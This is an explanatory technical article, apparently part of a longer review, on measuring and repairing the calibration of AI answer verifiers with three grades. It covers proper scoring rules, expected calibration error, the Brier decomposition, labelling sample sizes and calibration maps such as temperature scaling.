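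Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared records of successful and failed attempts. Using only the most probable score produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while the average produced none. Using a 20-level scale raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%. The average can still misrank a pair, however. On one pair, the most probable score on a five-point scale ranked the successful attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied in 88. The average over 20 levels ranked it higher in 77 runs and lower in 23.

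The method needs token probabilities, which some leading models do not provide. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. In a single run, this ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

An average score of 0.8 does not mean that an answer has an 80% probability of being correct. Kwok and colleagues measure how well their scores separate successes from failures, although they call the scores better calibrated. They also use the sigmoid function to convert the difference between two rescaled scores into a preference probability. Because that difference cannot exceed 1, the preference probability cannot exceed about 0.73, even when one attempt is clearly right and the other wrong. A single scale also has no natural place for the off-task grade, since a middling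 score could mean either that an answer is doubtful or that there is no answer.

### Training with proper scoring rules

Most trained verifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gave to the true grade. In the worked example, the loss is 0.24 if the response is correct, 1.74 if it is wrong and 3.24 if it is off-task. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

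Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Suppose a response is correct with probability q and the verifier states p. With logarithmic scoring, the expected score is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

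If an answer has probability q of being correct and the verifier states p, the expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, so the log score is strictly proper. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is also strictly proper. Absolute error is not, because when q is 0.8 the expected error is smallest if the verifier states 1, so training on it would reward exaggeration. Rewarding only correct verdicts gives the verifier no reason to report its confidence accurately, because stating 0.51 earns the same reward as stating 0.99.

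Zhang and colleagues train their verifier, GenRM, as an ordinary language model with a cross-entropy loss. GenRM learns to write "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". A second version, GenRM-CoT, learns to write a step-by-step check before its verdict. For grade-school mathematics, the training checks came from another model that received a reference solution, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. GenRM-CoT itself does not receive the reference solution. When it picked the best of several candidate solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

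A proper scoring rule gives a verifier the best expected score when its probabilities match those in the training data, but the responses it later grades may differ from those data. Zhang and colleagues train their classifier-style verifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If 90% of the responses such a verifier later grades are correct, and nothing else differs from training, a response it rates at 0.5 has a 0.9 probability of being correct.

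### The Explanatory Verifier

When a verifier writes its confidence as a number, no one can give it the right number to learn from, because the only available label is whether the response was correct. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a target number by letting the model choose one and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B in this way. Its Explanatory Verifier receives a question and two responses, without the hidden reasoning that preceded them. The verifier writes out its reasoning, then rates each response from 0 (confident that it is wrong) to 10 (confident that it is correct). The mathematics training set contained 3,634 triples of a question and two responses, of which 294 were held out for validation.

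The reward first converts a rating v into a number between 0.1 and 0.9:

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

The reward is the sum, over the two responses, of log p̂ if the response is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. Keeping p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents a single confident error from producing a very large penalty. The last column below gives the average reward for a response that has an 80% chance of being correct.

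| Rating v | p̂ | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.545 |
| 8.75 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.500 |
| 8 | 0.74 | −0.30 | −1.35 | −0.510 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.693 |

If the true probability is 0.8, the best rating is 8.75. A rating of v therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v. Reading it as v/10 gives a probability that is too high for ratings above 5 and too low for ratings below 5. Because ratings can't go above 10, a rating of 10 is best for every true probability from 0.9 to 1. The verifier isn't rewarded for distinguishing 91% from 99%, so its ratings could not support a threshold of 0.95.

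Garg and colleagues chose the logarithmic reward because squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes. Squared error is also strictly proper, so the incentive itself cannot explain this, and the cause probably lies in how the training progressed. They used GRPO, a method that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When they added programming problems, many outputs hit the length limit before finishing, and the ratings clustered around 5. They responded by doubling the limit, removing the hardest problems and rewarding more varied outputs.

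At the start of training, the model rated nearly everything highly. After training, it was much better at recognising pairs in which both responses were wrong, and its ratings for correct and incorrect responses differed more. This shows better discrimination, but not necessarily better calibration.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Verifiers that reason before they give a verdict are often more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found this for models trained to reason, such as Qwen3-4B. But reasoning tends to push the probabilities of the verdict tokens towards 0 and 1.

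Wang and colleagues asked judge models to score responses with and without writing a brief explanation first. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, explaining first reduced the average standard deviation of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the average score. The judges were predicting human preferences, and a written explanation may help less with that than with checking a calculation.

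The effect was more extreme in *Cherry-pick Override*, where the model gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 responses, the model decided for or against a claim that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. If those labels are right, at least a fifth of the verdicts were wrong despite being almost certain. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) describes the same polarisation in models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search. None of these experiments graded answers against a reference, so the size of the effect in that task is uncertain. However, the likely cause applies to any verifier that reasons before giving its verdict.

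A verifier usually states a conclusion in its reasoning before it gives its verdict, so the final token only repeats that conclusion. The token's probability then shows how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, not how likely the reasoning is to be right. Suppose 8 of 10 runs conclude that a response is correct, and each run gives its own verdict a probability of 0.999. Each verdict looks almost certain on its own, but the average probability of "correct" over the ten runs is 0.80.

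Zhang and colleagues recover this uncertainty by averaging the probability of "Yes" over 32 separately written checks. For one wrong solution to a competition problem, the average was 0.438, although the check they print ends in a firm "No". That average means about 14 of the 32 checks accepted the solution, if each probability was close to 0 or 1. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that every check repeats. Kwok and colleagues found that accuracy gains shrank as they added runs, which they attribute to shared errors on harder examples.

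## What calibration means with three grades, and how to measure it

A verifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed shares of each grade. With only two grades, this is a single requirement, because the probability of "wrong" is one minus the probability of "correct". With three grades, a verifier can get one probability right and still divide the remainder badly between the other two. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes three definitions of calibration.

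### Three definitions

Let p = (p₁, p₂, p₃) be the probabilities that a verifier gives to the grades correct, wrong and off-task. Let Y be the true grade and V the verifier's verdict.

Confidence calibration is usually the weakest requirement and concerns only the verdict. Of all verdicts given with confidence a, a share a must be right:

P(Y = V | max p = a) = a

Classwise calibration looks at each grade alone, whether or not it is the verdict. Of all responses that receive probability a for grade k, a share a must have that grade:

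P(Y = k | pₖ = a) = a, for each grade k

Multiclass calibration, the strongest, concerns the whole vector. Among all responses that receive the vector s, the shares of the three grades must equal s:

P(Y = k | p = s) = sₖ, for each grade k

Suppose a verifier gives the same vector, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), to 100 responses, of which 60 are correct, 10 wrong and 30 off-task.

| Grade | Stated probability | Observed share | Stated minus observed |
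|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Off-task | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The verdict is always "correct" and is right 60% of the time, so its 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the other two probabilities are each off by 0.2. An evaluator who added up the probabilities over 100 responses would expect 60 correct and 30 wrong, and would report that 67% of attempted answers were correct. The true figure is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

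This verifier fails both the classwise and multiclass definitions. The two give the same result here because the verifier always gives the same vector. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example where the two differ. The table shows their example with the three grades in place of their numbered classes, and each row stands for ten responses.

| Stated vector | Correct | Wrong | Off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
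| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Twenty responses receive a 0.4 probability of being correct, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them (40%) are. Every other probability of a single grade also matches the observed frequency, so the example is classwise calibrated. It is not multiclass calibrated, because no row has the mix of grades that its vector implies. It also fails confidence calibration, since only 7 of the 20 verdicts with confidence 0.4 (35%) are right. Classwise calibration therefore does not guarantee confidence calibration, although Silva Filho and colleagues describe such exceptions as rare. Multiclass calibration guarantees both.

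How much calibration an evaluator needs depends on its use. To estimate the share of correct responses, it needs only calibrated probabilities for "correct". Deciding which verdicts to trust requires calibrated confidence. A score that treats wrong and off-task responses differently requires the probabilities for each grade to be calibrated separately. Only a decision that weighs all three probabilities for each response, such as whether to regrade, regenerate or leave it, requires calibration under the multiclass definition.

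### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major ways of measuring calibration. The most common ones start by sorting labelled responses into bins of similar probability. Weather forecasters were doing this by 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from that year that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%.

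A reliability diagram plots these comparisons, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. In a diagram of confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. Each point should be plotted at the mean probability in its bin, because the centre of the bin can mislead. If a verifier gave only probabilities of 0 and 1 and was always right, a diagram with two bins plotted at their centres would place its points at 0.25 and 0.75 on the horizontal axis and make it look badly miscalibrated. Lane adds error bars, which matter a lot when bins are small. With 15 forecasts, the standard error of the 53% is 13 percentage points, so the 1920 forecasters may have been perfectly calibrated in that bin. For a verifier with three grades, one diagram for the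 confidence and one for each grade show most of what an evaluator needs.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the confidence diagram to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n responses, acc(b) is the share of its verdicts that are right and conf(b) is its mean confidence, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here is an invented example with 500 verdicts in three bins.

| Mean confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
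|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 220 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.06. Because it uses absolute gaps, it does not show whether the verifier is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap, mean confidence minus overall accuracy, shows the direction. Here it is 0.81 − 0.75 = +0.06, so the verifier is overconfident on average. The two figures are equal because the verifier is overconfident in all three bins. If 60 of the first 100 verdicts had been right, the ECE would still be 0.06, but the signed gap would fall to 0.04.

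Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, found that Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice, true-or-false and rating questions about business records, was underconfident. Its mean confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767, a signed gap of −0.214. Because it was underconfident in every bin, the ECE equalled the size of that gap, 0.214, with 10, 15 or 20 bins. The direction of the gap matters because an underconfident verifier sends too many good verdicts to human reviewers, while an overconfident one lets errors through.

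The classwise error applies the same calculation to each grade's probability and averages the three results. For the verifier that always gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ECE is 0 and the classwise error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13. The average can still obscure a failure on a rare grade. If 2% of responses are off-task and the verifier always gives that grade a probability of zero, the gap is only 0.02 and adds less than 0.01 to the average. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) allows for this by weighting each class by its importance. Publishing the three errors separately is simpler and shows the error for each grade.

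### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score needs no bins. For each response, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the true grade counts as 1 and the others as 0:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

The score ranges from 0 for certainty in the right grade to 2 for certainty in a wrong one. Papers that deal with two outcomes often square the error of only one probability, which halves the score, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The table compares the verifier's probability vector with the one that matches the observed share of each grade.

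| True grade | Responses | Score for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Score for (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Wrong | 10 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Off-task | 30 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Average | 100 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The difference of 0.08 is the squared calibration error, 0² + 0.2² + 0.2². This holds for any group of responses that receive the same vector. Let qₖ be the share of the group that has grade k. Each difference pₖ − yₖ equals (pₖ − qₖ) + (qₖ − yₖ). When we square this and average over the group, the cross term vanishes, because the average of yₖ is qₖ. What remains is

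average of (pₖ − yₖ)² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

Over the three grades, the first term sums to 0.08 and the second to 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.54. Silva Filho and colleagues call these the calibration loss and the refinement loss. Correcting the probabilities removes the calibration loss, but the refinement loss remains because the verifier gives the same vector to responses with different grades. It shrinks only if the verifier learns to distinguish those responses.

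Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rates, which are the overall shares of each grade. It depends only on the responses, so it is the same for every verifier. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the true shares in each group and the base rates. A verifier does better on discrimination when it sorts responses into groups whose true shares differ.

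Log loss, the cross-entropy used in training, divides in a similar way. In the running case it averages 1.12 for the verifier's vector and 0.90 for the honest one. The difference of 0.22 is again due entirely to miscalibration. If the verifier gives a probability of zero to the true grade of even one response, the average log loss is infinite. Evaluators therefore usually set a minimum probability, but the result can then depend on that minimum. The Brier score is always finite, so it is easier to use for a verifier that often gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

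### Calibration is not discrimination

A verifier that outputs the base rates for every response would be perfectly calibrated under all three definitions, with an ECE near zero, if the mix of responses stayed the same. But it would be useless for telling responses apart. The table compares it with two other verifiers on the same 100 responses. The last verifier in the table gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) to 50 responses, all correct, and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) to the other 50, of which 10 are correct, 10 wrong and 30 off-task.

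| Verifier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Always the base rates | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Two different vectors | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The verifier with two vectors is worse calibrated than the one that outputs the base rates, but far more useful. Its AUROC of 0.92 means it usually ranks a correct response above a wrong or off-task one.

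Resin gives a real example in which calibration improved while the predictions got worse on other measures. Across seven image classifiers, one method of adjusting the probabilities cut average miscalibration to a seventh of its original level, but more than doubled the Brier score and reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 89.0%. A study that reported only calibration error had ranked this method best.

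AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Nandakishore rescaled Laya's confidences with a single fitted number, a method called temperature scaling. On held-out decisions, ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.037, while the AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.766 to 0.780.

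With three grades, it also has to be clear which grades an AUROC compares. A verifier's probability of "correct" may separate correct responses from all others very well, even if the verifier cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a response that gives none. A separate AUROC for off-task responses would reveal that. AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from mistaken ones, which is what an evaluator needs to know when choosing which verdicts to recheck.

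Few developers report calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent families of language models. They also warn that researchers commonly use language models as judges without checking whether the judges' confidence is calibrated.

### Why the ECE depends on the bins and the sample

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a verifier gives a confidence of 0.85 to 100 verdicts, of which 95 are right, and 0.95 to another 100, of which 85 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1 has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so its gap is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.9 gives two bins, each with a gap of 0.10. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of bins, a badly miscalibrated model can have a binned error of zero. They also measured the calibration of an image classifier on 25,000 labelled images. With the usual 15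 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

Where the bin boundaries fall also matters, especially for verifiers that state their confidence as a number. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that most of GPT-5.2's stated confidences on a set of exam questions fell on a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by about 13%, because many answers moved to a different bin at once. When a verifier uses so few values, it is better to treat each value as its own bin.

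Narrow bins contain few verdicts, so the observed share in each bin differs from the true one by chance, and the ECE counts these differences as miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated verifier, the gap between confidence and observed share averages about 0.07 in a bin of 20 verdicts with confidence 0.8, and about 0.02 in a bin of 200. The ECE uses absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated verifier has an ECE above zero in almost any sample.

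*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that for the squared version of the ECE, this bias is at most the number of bins divided by the number of labels. The paper cites a recommendation to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of labels, which suggests about 10 bins for 1,000 labels.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this effect on a real dataset by drawing 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from a 771-item test of gender bias. Mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 is too low because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items overlap heavily. Independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The upward bias was fairly small here because the model was badly miscalibrated. It matters more for a good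 verifier, whose true calibration gaps are smaller than those that arise by chance.

Several estimators reduce these problems:

- Kumar and colleagues subtract the expected contribution of chance from the squared error in each bin. The number of labels needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method called ECE-sweep, which takes as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
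- Chatterjee and Barber do without bins. They sort the responses by probability, take the difference between outcome and probability for each, multiply the differences of neighbouring responses, and average the products. Chance errors in neighbours are independent and cancel on average, so what remains approximates the squared calibration error.

No estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every verifier, however many labels are available. A continuous probability hardly ever occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out that the true share jumps up and down between neighbouring values. Chatterjee and Barber give a formal version of this result. In practice, it is reasonable to assume that the true share changes fairly smoothly, in which case their estimator is close to the truth. If the assumption fails, their estimator will understate the error on average.

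Calibration is even harder to measure for whole vectors. A grid with steps of 0.1 divides the possible three-grade vectors into 100 cells, so 1,000 labels would average ten per cell, and many cells would be empty. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of labels needed to test multiclass calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes, though the task is manageable with only three grades.

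In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid the grid by training a model on part of the labelled data to correct the stated vectors, then measuring how much the corrections help on the rest. If the vectors were already calibrated, no correction could help on average. The estimate is on average no higher than the true error, because an imperfect correction misses some of it. Berta and colleagues tested five estimators on classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, using labels they had constructed so that the true error was known. Theirs was the most accurate, typically recovering about 70% of the absolute error but only 30% of the squared error. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's vectors are calibrated.

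### How many labelled responses to collect

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) uses the standard formula for the number of labels n needed to estimate a share q to within a margin ε, with 95% confidence:

n > 1.96² × q(1 − q) / ε²

The table applies it to a verifier. In each row, the labels must come from the group described.

| Group | Expected share | Margin | Labels needed |
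|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with confidence near 0.8 | 0.80 right | ±0.05 | 246 |
| Verdicts with confidence near 0.95 | 0.95 right | ±0.02 | 457 |
| All responses | 0.03 off-task | ±0.01 | 1,118 |
| Responses with an off-task probability near 0.5 | 0.50 off-task | ±0.10 | 97 |

A reliability diagram with ten well-measured bins therefore takes a few thousand labels. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate the signed gap because it needs no bins.

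Checking the off-task grade takes the most labels. If 3% of responses are off-task, 1,000 random labels will include about 30 of them, and the estimated share will have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. That margin is too wide to distinguish a verifier whose off-task probabilities average 2.5% from one whose average is 3.5%. Checking off-task probabilities near 0.5 takes far more labels. If only 2% of responses receive such a probability, an evaluator would have to label about 4,850 random responses to find 97 of them.

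Choosing responses by the probability the verifier gave them requires much less labelling than choosing them at random. Calibration concerns the share of responses with a given probability that have the grade, and labelling more of those responses does not change that share. The evaluator only has to weight the groups by their true sizes when computing an overall figure such as the ECE. Choosing responses because they look off-task to a person would distort the result.

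Some labels must still go to responses with off-task probabilities near zero, because any missed cases would be among them. If none of these labeled responses is off-task, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. As a rule of thumb, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n after n labels, or 1% after 300.

### Several responses to one question

These formulas assume that the labels are independent. But an audit set often contains several responses to each question, and the verifier tends to make the same mistake on all of them. For example, if it fails to match 45° to the reference answer π/4, it may reject every response that ends in 45°. With m responses per question and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same question, the variance of an average such as accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 200 questions with 8 responses each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor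 is 3.1, so the 1,600 labels estimate the average about as precisely as 516 independent labels would.

The bootstrap can account for this. In the simplest version, an evaluator draws responses at random from the audit set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The evaluator recomputes the metric on the new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When questions have several responses, the evaluator should draw whole questions with all their responses. Otherwise, eight versions of one mistake count as eight separate pieces of evidence, and the interval comes out too narrow.

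Nandakishore's data had five decisions about each record, and he resampled whole records 10,000 times. His interval for accuracy was about 1.19 times as wide as the one from resampling single decisions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between decisions about the same record. The correlation may well be higher for a verifier, particularly on off-task responses. One flawed or unusually long question can make a model loop on every attempt, so 30 off-task responses might come from only six questions. For this grade, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of different questions than on the number of responses.

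Resampling shows how much an ECE estimate varies but does not remove its upward bias, and can even increase that bias because each resampled set adds a second layer of chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead builds an interval for the squared version of the ECE around a bias-corrected estimate, and finds it more powerful than intervals based on resampling. When comparing two verifiers, it helps to compute both verifiers' scores on each resampled set of questions and look at the difference, because questions that are hard for both affect both scores and much of this shared variation cancels out.

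## Repairing the probabilities, and why repairs fail to transfer

If an audit set shows that a verifier's probabilities are miscalibrated, its developer can often correct them without retraining the verifier. The developer fits a function, called a calibration map, that adjusts the stated probabilities to better match the audit labels, then applies it to the probabilities for every later response. This takes little compute, but it works only while later responses resemble those in the audit set.

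### Three kinds of map

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The table shows the probabilities at three temperatures for the earlier scores of 2.0 for "correct", 0.5 for "wrong" and −1.0 for "off-task".

| T | Scores after division | Correct | Wrong | Off-task |
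|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0, 1.0, −2.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.25, −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

At T = 2, for example, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.28 and 0.61, which add up to 4.61, so the largest probability is 2.72 / 4.61, or 0.59. To fit T, the developer chooses the value that minimizes average log loss on labelled responses. If a verifier returns only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the scores.

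Temperature scaling divides the verifier's scores by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so it never changes the verdict. It can correct a verifier that is consistently overconfident or underconfident, but not one that is biased toward a particular grade. With two grades, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, even if 70% of the responses that receive it are correct.

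Per-grade scaling can correct this by giving each grade its own factor and offset, so that zₖ becomes aₖzₖ + bₖ. If a verifier gives "off-task" too little probability, an offset of 1 for that grade raises it from 0.04 to 0.10 in the worked example and lowers the other two in proportion. The same offset can change a verdict from "wrong" to "off-task", as when it moves probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64. But the developer has to fit five free parameters instead of one, and some of them depend on the few off-task responses in the audit set. The usual version for two grades, Platt scaling, applies one factor and one offset to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

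Isotonic regression adjusts probabilities without a fixed formula, requiring only that a higher stated probability never leads to a lower adjusted one. It sorts the responses by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of correct responses falls as the probability rises. Suppose a verifier gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to four equally large groups, of which 10%, 45%, 35% and 90% are correct. Isotonic regression merges the middle two and returns 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90. It can fix almost any distortion, as long as the true share of correct responses rises with the stated probability. In a small sample, however, it also fits random variation. If the twelve highest-rated responses all happen to be correct, every later response in that range gets a probability of 1. For three grades, the developer fits one curve per grade and rescales the results to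 add up to 1.

### What a single temperature can achieve

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) trained a small grader whose probabilities needed only temperature scaling. The grader is EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter encoder, with a classification head. The encoder takes the question, the response and the reference answer together, and the head returns the probability that the response is correct. The only grades are correct and incorrect, so an off-task response has to count as incorrect.

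The responses came from 36 open models answering multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage, and mathematics problems. A much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled them, and the grader was trained on about a million labelled responses from seven benchmarks. Eleven people also labelled 3,212 responses and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them. The grader matched Nemotron's labels on 97.7% of multiple-choice responses, 93.9% of mathematics responses and 89.2% of responses about a passage. A rule-based checker matched them on 88.8%, 87.3% and 73.0%, respectively.

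The grader's raw probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and scaling them with a temperature of 1.75 brought them almost exactly onto the diagonal of a reliability diagram. The scaling lowers 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.99 to 0.93, so the raw values had been too extreme. Accuracy hardly changed when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues moved the cut-off for accepting a response, which suggests that few responses had middling probabilities.

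The diagram measures calibration against labels from a model, Nemotron. If those labels differ from human ones in 2.5% of cases, whatever the grade, a response with a 0.99 probability of being labeled "correct" by Nemotron has about a 0.97 probability (0.99 × 0.975 + 0.01 × 0.025) of being labeled correct by a person. Fitting a temperature to Nemotron's labels cannot remove this difference.

Laya, the underconfident model for business records, needed the opposite correction. Nandakishore preregistered the analysis plan for his study of possible repairs, then fitted each map on 200 of the 400 test records and tested it on the other 200. The best single temperature, 0.469, removed most of the calibration error. Laya's released settings divide the scores by between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowers the model's confidence when it needed to be raised.

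### Overfitting and contaminated labels

More flexible maps did little better than the single temperature, and one did much worse.

| Map | Log loss, fitting half | Log loss, held-out half | ECE, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released settings) | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.204 |
| One temperature | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.037 |
| One temperature per question type | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.040 |
| Per-option scaling for multiple-choice questions | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.031 |
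| Isotonic regression | 0.446 | 0.774 | 0.051 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest log loss on the records used to fit it and the highest on the others, where it did worse than no repair. It gave some correct answers probabilities near zero. A few such cases barely affect the ECE but can account for most of the log loss, which is why isotonic regression looks worse by log loss than by ECE.

Nandakishore had preregistered a rule to adopt the map with the lowest log loss on the fitting half, so he had to adopt isotonic regression. He then retrained the model and fitted the maps on 240 other records, and the rule selected isotonic regression again. This time isotonic regression had no significant advantage in log loss on the test records, while every temperature-based map had one. The rule was therefore at fault, at least with samples this small. A developer comparing maps needs labels that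 were not used to fit any of them.

Fitting a map on the verifier's own training data is also a mistake. A model usually does better on examples it has trained on, so higher confidence is justified there than on new examples. Nandakishore measured the effect on his retrained model. Temperatures fitted on fresh records ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 and gave an ECE of 0.024 on test records. Those fitted on 400 training decisions ranged from 0.22 to 0.40, which made the model too confident and gave an ECE of 0.087. He regards this effect as an upper bound for Laya, whose developers had held back some decisions from partly familiar records.

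These results concern agreement with a teacher, the language model whose answers supplied the labels. Each label averages three of the teacher's answers, and when the dataset's publishers compared a fresh answer with the others, it agreed only 73.5% of the time. Laya's accuracy is higher, at 76.7%, so Laya has probably learned some of the teacher's habits along with the task. A calibrated 0.9 from Laya means that the label agrees nine times in ten, but the label may be wrong. Laya also has no reference answers to compare with, so the study is better evidence about how maps behave in small samples than about how well answer graders can be calibrated.

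### One map for all verdicts, or one for each

A single map may suit one verdict better than another. Suppose a verifier reports a confidence of 0.9 for 100 verdicts. Eighty of them are "correct", and 85% of those are right. The other twenty are "wrong", and 95% of those are right. A map that receives only the confidence must return the same number for all 100, and its best choice is the average, 0.87. That is 0.02 too high for the "correct" verdicts and 0.08 too low for the "wrong" ones.

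Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, prove the general rule. At any score u, the best single map returns

m(u) = w(u) q₁(u) + (1 − w(u)) q₂(u)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of right verdicts of each kind and w is the first kind's share of all verdicts with that score. The error for one kind is the other kind's share times the gap between q₁ and q₂, so the rarer verdict gets the larger error. A two-grade verifier can avoid the problem if the map receives the probability of "correct" instead of the confidence. The two verdicts then lie on opposite sides of 0.5, and isotonic regression can adjust each side separately. A temperature can't, because it treats 0.9 and 0.1 as mirror images.

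Sandoval and Topcu tested the idea on three safety classifiers, which label exchanges with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They trained probes on the classifiers' internal states to estimate whether each verdict agreed with a written policy, and reversed the verdicts that were probably wrong. In all 60 comparisons, using separate probes and maps for safe and unsafe verdicts led to higher agreement with the policy than using a single probe and map for both.

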